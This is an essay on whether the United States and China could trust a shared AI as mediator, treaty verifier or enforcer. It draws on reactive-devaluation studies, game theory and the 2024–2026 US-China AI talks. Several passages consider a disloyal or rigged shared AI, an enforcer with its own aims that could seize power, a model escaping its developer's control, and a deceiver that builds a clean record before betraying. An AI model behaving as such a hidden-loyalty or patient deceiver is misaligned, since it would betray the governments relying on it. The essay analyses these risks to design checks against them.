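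Vallone and colleagues expected mediators, referees and arbitrators to face the same accusations. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008), which draws partly on peace work in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, explains that people in a conflict tend to treat their own view as simply the facts. They therefore expect an objective outsider to agree with them, and take disagreement as a sign of hostility. If the outsider were an AI, they could also readily explain its disagreement by supposing that somebody had rigged it.

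### How a proposal loses its appeal

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes an experiment from the last years of the Cold War. Researchers asked American passers-by about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons and then make further cuts. They told some people that President Reagan had proposed the plan, others that a group of neutral analysts had, and others that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had. The share who thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States was 90% when it was attributed to Reagan, 80% when it was attributed to the analysts and 44% when it was attributed to Gorbachev.

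People rated a proposal almost as favorably when it was attributed to neutral analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan, which is encouraging for an AI mediator that both publics regard as neutral. If one of the rivals built the shared AI, the other might instead treat its proposals more like the one attributed to Gorbachev.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real negotiating texts in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross said that Israelis even preferred a Palestinian plan labelled as Israeli to an Israeli plan labelled as Palestinian. In a second study by Maoz and colleagues, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian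 plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an enemy's support for it is useful information. A state that suspects a hidden loyalty in its rival's AI has good reason to discount the AI's advice. Discounting becomes a mistake when the state is no longer unsure of the proposal's worth, for example when a government rejects a launcher ceiling that its own analysts recommended the week before.

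Devaluation doesn't always occur. The same study found that Israeli support for the Geneva Accords, an unofficial peace plan, didn't fall when people learned that most Palestinians favoured it. An agreement is worth little unless the other side will carry it out, so the other side's approval can count in its favour. But *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* found that Israeli Jews' opinion of an Israeli concession depended on whether a news report said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. An AI mediator could avoid this problem by collecting both governments' answers in secret and revealing them at the same time, so that neither would know the other's reaction when it decided.

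### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator took place in Britain and is described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It tested the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members then criticised the statement they liked best, and the system revised it.

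The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, members became less divided after discussion through the machine, but not after simply exchanging opinions.

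The evidence on fairness is weaker. When 155 outside raters assessed whether each statement fairly summarized the group's opinions, the difference between machine and human was not statistically significant, although according to the paper's summary, outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness. The raters did think the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

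The participants were also not enemies. They lived in one country, shared a language and had nothing to lose if a statement went against them. Their human mediators were not professionals. With only two states voting, a simulated election would often end in a tie. A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who naturally write in other languages or non-standard English. An AI mediator could therefore serve an American delegation better than a Chinese one because it predicted the Americans' preferences more accurately.

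### Common ground between Israelis and Palestinians

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project involving more than 100 peacebuilders from opposite sides of a war, held between April and July 2024. Some were Jewish or Palestinian citizens of Israel, and others were Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The project combined online dialogues, language models and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders.

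This is a remarkable level of agreement for the middle of a war, but the participants already worked for peace. In a comparison by Maoz and colleagues, Jewish "hawks" and Arabs thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not. Konya and colleagues probably recruited the people least likely to devalue a proposal because of who made it. Their work was also a case study, so it can't show how much of the agreement was due to the AI.

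The more recent *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators directly. In its experiments, human sellers argued with a buyer and had either an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were online workers. The disputes were commercial, so the sellers had no national loyalty to set aside. The three-way design would suit political disputes too.

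### Changing only the nationality of the AI

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether an AI's supposed nationality matters. In April 2026, 403 American adults each debated a chatbot for three rounds. The researchers told some it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against whatever the person believed.

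Before the debate, people were less willing to trust the supposedly Chinese model as they might trust a person, for example to mean well, but they were no less confident in its technical ability. Yet they didn't argue with it more than with the American model, and it changed their minds about as much.

This result may be compatible with the disarmament experiment, where changing the name cut approval by half. The American passers-by were judging a deal in which Gorbachev had an obvious interest. Liu and colleagues' participants debated either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. A Chinese company had little obvious stake in the second question and perhaps only a little more in the first. An AI's nationality might matter much more in a dispute between the two countries.

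The result also suggests the opposite danger, that people who say they distrust a rival's AI may still be influenced by its arguments. A delegation could reject a shared AI's proposals but still adopt its description of the problem.

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents who trusted institutions more felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT and judged its competence more favourably. This advantage was weaker among those who trusted institutions less. The survey can't isolate the effect of national origin because the two products differ in many other ways. The sample also leaned towards young students. Huang and colleagues also cite parallel surveys in China and the United States, in which people trusted their own government most and the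 rival government least on global AI governance.

Liu and colleagues wrote that the effect of an AI's perceived nationality on persuasion was unknown before their experiment. That experiment had no neutral label, no Chinese participants and no ruling to accept or reject. A direct test of mediation would show Americans and Chinese the same rulings on an invented collision between their navies. Researchers would vary the AI's stated origin (American, Chinese, Swiss or jointly built) and whether the ruling favoured the participant's country, favoured the rival or split the blame. Participants would rate the AI's fairness before and after seeing the ruling, and say whether their government should accept it.

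That makes 24 combinations of nationality, label and ruling. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group, or roughly 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 70% between any two groups. They could then tell some participants that experts from both countries had audited the AI, to measure how much of the distrust an audit removes.

### Whether a machine seems more impartial

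Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that Americans generally thought a procedure with a human judge was fairer than one with an AI judge, even though a machine has no career, friends or temper to bias it. The gap narrowed when the AI gave people a hearing and explained its decision in terms they could understand. A shared AI could also hear two delegations and explain its decisions to them in this way.

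People may also stop seeing an AI as impartial after it rules against them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. Human arbitrators have the same problem, as Argentina showed when it rejected the Beagle Channel award. The problem matters most for an arbiter whose rulings are binding, because a mediator's proposal needs both sides' consent.

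One response is to aim for approval by both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as the one that two political camps approve of most equally, excluding any answer if another would raise one camp's approval without lowering the other's. Suppose 70% of Americans and 68% of Chinese would approve of answer A, 85% of Americans and 60% of Chinese would approve of answer B, and 40% of both groups would approve of answer C. C has equal approval but is excluded because A has higher approval in both groups. A is the neutral answer because its approval is more evenly balanced than B's.

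This definition avoids deciding who is right, but a side can gain by complaining. If the Americans understated their approval of every answer by 25 points, A would score 45% with them and 68% with the other side, while B would score 60% with both. The AI would then choose B, the answer the Americans preferred.

### From citizens to governments

Almost all of these participants were private individuals with little at stake. A government makes decisions through ministries, intelligence services and rival factions, and experiments on students cannot predict how much it will discount a proposal. But officials may share the reaction found in these experiments, and their voters probably will.

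Officials can check an AI in ways the public can't. They can ask it to judge the same dispute with the countries' names swapped, or compare a finding with their own satellite images. But expertise may not be enough to make them judge the AI fairly, since the more knowledgeable students in the television experiment saw more bias. A government could guard against this by having its analysts score the terms of several unsigned proposals, including its own, its rival's and the AI's, before they learn who wrote each one. Experienced analysts would sometimes guess the author, but they would still have to find fault with specific terms.

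When a government complains that an AI is biased, outsiders can't easily tell whether it believes this. Vallone and colleagues noted that partisans sometimes allege bias just to get better treatment. People are more likely to rate an AI sincerely in an anonymous experiment, so experiments may miss much of the distrust that governments would express as a bargaining tactic.

Leaders also have to defend an agreement at home. Bland and Ross emphasise conflict within each side, where moderates need support for a realistic deal and hardliners try to wreck it. An opposition politician in Washington could attack a treaty simply by saying that a Chinese machine had written it. The state with weaker AI might also find it humiliating to accept its rival's system as mediator. Bland and Ross warn that a weaker party will resist terms reached through a humiliating process, even if those terms would leave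 it better off. Mathen and Sharma report that AI in peace processes raises concerns about sovereignty, and that trust suffers when powerful actors use the tools to advance their own interests.

But leaders can also change public opinion. *From Geneva to Disengagement*, a study from the United States Institute of Peace, found that Israelis did not regard dismantling settlements as legitimate until Prime Minister Ariel Sharon announced a plan to do it. Reagan's name had a similar effect on the disarmament plan. If the leaders of both sides presented an AI's terms as their own, each public might judge the terms by its own leader's name. The leaders would have to disclose the AI's part in the talks, because if it came out later, their opponents could say they had hidden it for a reason.

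## Distrust on both sides and the fear of the rival's gain

Two governments could win their publics over to a shared AI and still refuse to use it, because each suspects the other. The argument that this makes a shared AI infeasible runs as follows:

1. Each state suspects any AI system that the other has built, trained, hosted or altered.
2. No test can remove that suspicion.
3. Being deceived by a disloyal AI costs a state more than going without one.
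4. Therefore neither state will rely on a shared AI.

Premise 1 describes current relations well. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Washington increasingly treats China's AI as a systemic challenge, while China widely sees the American-led AI framework as an exclusive alliance meant to contain it. Xiao adds that in Western security thinking, rules and transparency can build trust, while in Chinese diplomacy trust is more often a precondition for cooperation. If so, an American proposal to begin with mutual audits might seem premature to Beijing. Xiao still recommends limited technical cooperation, arguing that it can reduce miscalculation even if it doesn't create trust.

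Premise 2 is true as worded, since no known audit catches every hidden loyalty. But a state only needs enough confidence in the model to pass its threshold for reliance, even if some suspicion remains. In the earlier treaty example, an imperfect audit raised a state's confidence just past that threshold, although there was still almost a one in ten chance that the model was disloyal.

Under premise 3, a state must be more than 50% confident that the system is sound before using it, but it need not be certain. Even if the loss from deception were 99 times the gain from a sound system, the threshold would be 99%. Certainty would be required only if the loss were unlimited or the gain were zero. The premise is false for low-risk work such as translating published documents. It also relies on the assumption that going without the system is safe, which may be false for two governments in a crisis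 that have no other mediator.

The argument works only if premise 2 is the stronger claim that no available test can bring both states above their thresholds. That claim is plausible today for a binding arbiter or an adviser on grand strategy, but much less so for a system that counts launchers in satellite images, because each side can check the count.

### Two states that both want to cooperate

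A state also has to predict what its rival will do. Suppose Washington trusts a shared AI treaty verifier but thinks Beijing doubts it. Washington will expect Beijing to keep extra missiles as insurance and will want extra missiles of its own. The arrangement can fail this way even if both governments privately think the AI is honest.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) takes its version from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All the hunters prefer a share of the stag, but they will chase a rabbit if they doubt that the others will stay.

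Suppose each state can either commit, by limiting its weapons on the strength of the shared AI's findings, or hold back. Its own payoffs are:

| | The other state commits | The other state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It commits | 4 | −6 |
| It holds back | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual commitment to any other outcome. If q is the chance that the other commits, committing is worth 4q − 6(1 − q) and holding back is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Committing is better only when q is above 8/9, or about 89%. Two states that each put the chance at 80% would expect 2 from committing and 2.8 from holding back. Both would therefore hold back and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would get if both committed.

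Governments can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building a line after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

The required q is high mainly because of the −6, and Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind such failures. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. If American satellites would expose Chinese cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 1, the required q would drop to 75%, and a government that put q at 80% would commit.

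### Steps that a dishonest state would avoid

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that a pure stag hunt could stop two states from cooperating, since they could solve it by talking. That would be right if each knew that the other preferred to cooperate. But a rival might be an exploiter, which gains more, say 6 instead of 3, from holding back while the other commits. An exploiter would make the same promises as an honest state, so a promise can't show which kind of state the rival is. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to bluff, and the warning had little effect on them.

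An action can be more informative than a promise if it costs an exploiter more than an honest state. Suppose the 80% is each government's estimate that its rival is honest, and that either state can let the other's inspectors into a data centre of their choice. This costs an honest state 0.5 in lost privacy, but could ruin the plans of a state with a secret programme. If honest states always agree and three out of four exploiters refuse, then a government whose rival has agreed can raise its confidence to

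0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

This is above the required 89%. If two honest states both open a data centre, both can commit, and each gets 3.5 instead of 2.

Spending money alone would not have the same effect. Being trusted raises an honest state's payoff from 2 to 4 and an exploiter's from 2 to 6, so the exploiter would be willing to spend more. Patell and Guest find the same problem with a state that is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. An aggressive state would gladly pay any cost that didn't depend on its later behaviour, because it has more to gain than a peaceful one from making its rivals feel safe. They see more promise in costs that a state recovers by behaving well, such as assets that it places in escrow and loses if it breaks its word.

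### When an honest AI helps the rival more

States can also reject an AI that both know to be honest, if the rival would gain more from it. Joseph Grieco made the general argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). With no world government to protect them, states worry that a partner will later turn a larger gain into power over them. Grieco expressed a state's utility from an agreement as

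U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a shared AI would bring one state 10 and its rival 14. If k is 1.5, the first state's utility is 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, and it accepts. If k is 3, its utility is 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and it refuses, although it would have been 10 better off in absolute terms.

If the rival handed over 2 of its gain, each state would get 12, the gap would disappear and the first state would accept at any k. The first state doesn't need full equality, though. At k = 3, a transfer of 0.3 narrows the gap from 4 to 3.4 and lifts its utility just above zero. Such payments have a precedent in classical balance-of-power politics, where, Fearon notes, a state that gained territory was expected to allow others compensating gains, and sometimes did. The state that benefited less from a shared AI could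 receive extra computing time or pay a smaller share of the costs.

Grieco expected k to be lowest between long-standing allies and higher when a state was in decline or its partner could easily turn the gains into military strength. His main evidence, presented in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), came from trade. He argued that the European Community resisted parts of the agreements on public procurement and technical standards because it expected the United States to gain more, even though the Community was also gaining.

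Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objects that the formula leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A state facing destruction will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. The omission also matters for crisis diplomacy, because a utility of −2 is a reason to turn down a shared mediator in quiet times, but not when the likely alternative is a war worth −50. Lieshout also shows that the formula can contradict Grieco's statement that states decline deals that favour their partners. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the state's utility is 0.5, so it accepts a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much.

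### When the gap should worry a state

Two replies in 1991 narrowed the argument. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors. Suppose the deal worth 10 and 14 leaves three other competitors with nothing. The state that gains 10 falls behind one rival but moves ahead of three. Its four rivals gain 3.5 on average, so if it compares itself with that average, it comes out ahead and should accept the deal whatever its k.

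The United States and China are so far ahead of other countries in AI that the two-state case describes them better. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The assurance game above is not a prisoner's dilemma, but under Grieco's formula it becomes one at quite a low k because one of its outcomes is very lopsided. A state that holds back while its rival commits gets 3 and leaves the rival with −6, so its utility is 3 + 9k. Once k exceeds about 0.11, this is more than the 4 it would get from mutual commitment. A mild concern for relative position could therefore lead a state to exploit a rival it would otherwise have cooperated with.

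Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay written for students, explains that how much a state cares about its rival's gains therefore depends on its security, so theorists should account for the level of concern instead of assuming it. In the formula, k would change with the circumstances. It should be high for an AI whose advice helps to design missiles, and close to zero for one that helps two coastguards avoid collisions, because having fewer collisions wouldn't help either state win a war.

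Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell had ignored other reasons states might be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal offered a further proof that concern about relative gains fades as the number of states grows.

### What the leading state could lose by sharing

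A shared adviser will usually help the weaker side more. Suppose the leading state's own AI gives sound advice 90% of the time, its rival's 80%, and a shared one would do so 92% of the time. The leader then gains 2 points and the rival gains 12. If k is the weight the leader gives to the 10-point gap between those gains, its utility is 2 − 10k, so it refuses once k is above 0.2, however honest the AI is. The rival would be eager to accept, which could make the leader suspicious.

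Sharing can also reveal methods. An adviser that explains its reasoning shows how its makers weigh evidence about, say, submarine movements. A rival can also use the answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation, and each answer could help it catch up.

The fear of copying has already caused a dispute. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

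OpenAI complained that its own product had made a rival stronger, not that DeepSeek's model had deceived anyone. The rival's gain resembles the kind Grieco described. But a company also has sales to lose, so the dispute is only weak evidence of how high k is for the US government.

Some uses of a shared AI carry a greater risk of copying than others. Distillation generally takes many answers. A mediator gives few, and the cap on queries that would protect each side's negotiating limits would also make the mediator harder to copy. A rival would learn little from a small model that counts bombers. The worst case for an American maker would be an adviser that thousands of Chinese officials consulted every day, and Beijing would have the same worry about an adviser it had built.

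### Promises that a rising power cannot make

Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly that some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that states hide their strength and resolve, as described in the sections on mediation. The other is the commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

Suppose two states divide 100 points now and another 100 in ten years. State A is rising, so its chance of winning a war would grow from 30% now to 80% in ten years. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to state B and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to A. Both would do better if B took all 100 points now and 35 later, which would give B 135 and A 65.

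But in ten years a war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B, so A could offer it 10 and B would have to accept. B can foresee this. Even if A concedes everything now, B can count on only 110 in total, so it attacks. Neither state has misjudged the other, and A may sincerely want peace.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war and disputes over strategic territory. AI could produce such shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first country to build superintelligent AI might become too strong for anyone to punish. Nobody could then hold it to its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to attack before it became that strong.

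### Whether an AI could enforce the bargain

On a more hopeful view, AI could remove this obstacle. Citizens can make binding contracts because their government punishes whoever breaks them. States have occasionally created such an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. Rival great powers, however, have never had one that they would trust with enough force. A very capable AI might become one if both sides could inspect it, train it together and hold its weights jointly. It would control enough weapons to punish a breach and would apply the agreed rules long after the leaders who signed had gone. In the example, it would make sure that B received its 35. The governments would not have to trust the AI completely as long as each believed the deal was better than the alternative, and small agreements could lead to larger ones.

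This reasoning fits Fearon's account, in which the problem arises because no third party can guarantee agreements. It also rightly requires sufficient confidence rather than certainty. But the confidence required would be extremely high, because a disloyal enforcer with an arsenal could conquer one of the states it served, while an arbiter can only issue rulings. If that loss were 99 times the gain, each government would have to be more than 99% sure of the system, and current inspection methods cannot provide nearly that much confidence.

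Creating the enforcer also involves a commitment problem. While the two states were handing over weapons, the one that had given up more would be vulnerable. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon notes that this kind of war can happen only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change the military odds. Many small transfers, made by both sides at the same time, could therefore reduce the danger. They would not help if one state was secretly building an AI that could defeat the enforcer, so the agreement would have to cover AI development too.

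Nobody could hold the enforcer to its commitments either. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's reasoning to conflicts between people and AI systems that have their own goals. He expects commitment problems in these conflicts too, because AI capabilities can jump quickly and the stronger party may then want new terms. If the enforcer's aims differed from those of both governments, the governments would have replaced one rising power with another.

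AI looks more useful against the other cause of war, hidden information. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan drew its confidence from better intelligence and an effective plan of attack. It could not explain that confidence without weakening the plan, and Russia would have had no reason to believe a claim without evidence. An AI in sealed hardware could have read both sides' plans and reported only the odds. Even the odds would have given Russia useful information, and it might have responded by sending reinforcements. Accurate information does not always bring peace, either. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

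A shared AI could also support a commitment without controlling any weapons. In the example, A would gain 25 by breaking its promise, because it would keep 90 of the later points instead of 65. If A had deposited assets worth 30 with a custodian beyond its reach, and would lose them by breaking its promise, A would do better to keep its promise. The AI would report whether A had complied, which is ordinary treaty verification. Patell and Guest explain that this may fail in the most dangerous case, where AI makes one country vastly richer and more powerful, because a deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to that country by the time the promise falls due.

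## Low-stakes joint use of AI by the United States and China

Rivals that distrust each other too much to rely on a shared verifier can still take smaller steps, called confidence-building measures, to reduce fear and show good faith without a full agreement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these measures as voluntary, non-binding ways to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They are meant to prevent wars that begin through accident or misreading, so they can help even when neither side gives up any of its aims.

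### The 1972 rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet destroyers on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to the carrier USS Essex. A captain in such an encounter had to guess whether he was watching harassment or the start of an attack.

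The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It was more formal than the measures Lonergan has in mind, but it had no inspectors or penalties. Ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They had to use agreed signals to show their intentions, and each government had to give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents. Because ordinary behaviour now followed known rules, a captain could tell a routine approach from a serious warning such as an aimed gun.

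Neither navy gave up any ships or stopped shadowing the other. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused. Dangerous encounters became less common, though the navies' own wish to avoid collisions may explain part of that. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without fighting. But in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed, a dispute over access that the agreement's rules on how ships should behave near each other could not settle.

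### What the two governments have agreed about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The wording would still allow an AI to recommend a launch, as long as a person decides.

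The two governments gave different accounts of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in The Standard, said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, confirming earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

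The dialogue took shape in September. Officials in New York discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and Xi then made a state visit to Washington. In the texts Lonergan quotes, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, while the Chinese side spoke of continuing a dialogue on AI and keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported the incident channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

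Most of the details were left for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the open questions: how to define a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Bessent gave the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

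Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a report for Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but they do not mention military decisions. The account of military decisions came from Bessent, who spoke on American television the next day. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second, narrower wording would still allow an autonomous drone to choose a minor target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has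 explained how the pledge will work.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's published remarks report a session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the next round as due that month. No result is known, so the dialogue is not yet evidence that the two countries can work together on testing.

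These agreements are all about AI, but none commits the United States and China to rely on the same AI system, and officials could run the incident channel by telephone and email. Lonergan adds that the September measures have no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. They are also easy to suspend. China broke off several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the Lima readout two years later welcomed their return.

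### Five possible first uses

The published texts do not propose a shared AI, so the uses below are candidates, not plans. They are listed roughly from lowest to highest stakes.

A shared AI could help the two countries translate and reconcile texts such as the September agreement. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and Xinhua's report to "AI-related incidents", which leaves it unclear whether a fault in a modest older model counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen only Trump uses that term, while Xi says "artificial intelligence". The AI could go through both language versions and list every pair of terms that might not match. Linguists could test it by planting mismatches to see how many it found, and by counting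 how often its suggested wording favoured each side. If it worked only on drafts that both sides already had, it would have no access to secrets. In a betrayal, one government might end up with a badly worded clause, but only if its own linguists missed the problem.

**Forecasting natural hazards.** Weather is the easiest case. Huawei and Google DeepMind have both built AI weather models, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run both and published their forecasts. The United States and China could do the same with a jointly chosen model and compare its forecasts with the actual weather every day. They would learn how accurate it was, whether its stated probabilities matched how often events happened, and whether updates made it worse. A sabotaged typhoon forecast could lead to deaths, but each country could check the model against forecasts from its own weather service.

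Other hazards carry higher stakes. A shared system could locate earthquakes and estimate the risk of aftershocks, though nobody can reliably predict individual earthquakes. The seismometers that supply its data also detect underground nuclear tests, so a compromised system might report a test as an earthquake. A pandemic model would need hospital data that a government might want to hide, and a false alarm could lead governments to close borders.

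The United States and China could agree on common safety tests, which each would run on its own models in its own laboratories. This fits the exchange that Bessent described. The laboratories could start by testing the same open-weight model. If one found that the model helped with dangerous requests 8% of the time and the other found 20%, they would know that their procedures differed before either reported on a secret model. The only shared AI would be a grader that marks the answers. To check it for bias, the two sides could give it identical answers labelled as American or Chinese and see whether the marks changed. A rigged grader could pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one, so people on both sides would also have to mark a sample themselves. The test questions are a separate risk, because a list of what a model must not explain about pathogens could help someone make one.

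**Triage on the incident channel.** A shared AI could translate incoming alerts, request missing details and rank the alerts by urgency. The governments could test it with invented incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and send each one twice with the countries reversed. They would learn whether the system ranked them consistently and whether it overreacted to vague or contradictory reports. If the system betrayed one side, the worst it could do would be to rank a real warning too low or raise a false one during a crisis over Taiwan. If duty officers read every message within an hour, a low rank would delay a warning by at most that long. The alerts would also reveal weaknesses in each country's AI, so each side should run its own copy of the system. Software cannot make a government answer, however, and China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary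 when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

**Monitoring a minor agreement.** The United States, China and eight other parties have an agreement that in effect bans commercial fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for an initial 16 years from 2021. Little commercial fishing happens there anyway. A shared AI could look for fishing vessels in satellite images and report them to all the parties. Each government could send its own ships through the area unannounced to test whether the system found them. If it found all 60 ships in such a test, the parties could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 5% of similar vessels, by the same rule as for random checks on a data centre. If the system were disloyal, the other parties could lose some fish, or one of them could be wrongly accused. This is the only one of the five uses that would rehearse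 the full work of a treaty verifier, including arguments over what counts as a violation.

### Whether trust carries over to higher stakes

A patient deceiver would want a good record in small matters so that it would be believed in a large one. Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British code-named Garbo, spent years sending German intelligence a mix of harmless truths and invention. In the early hours of 6 June 1944 he tried to warn the Germans of the Normandy landings, too late to help them. Three days later he told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. They believed him and kept strong forces waiting there.

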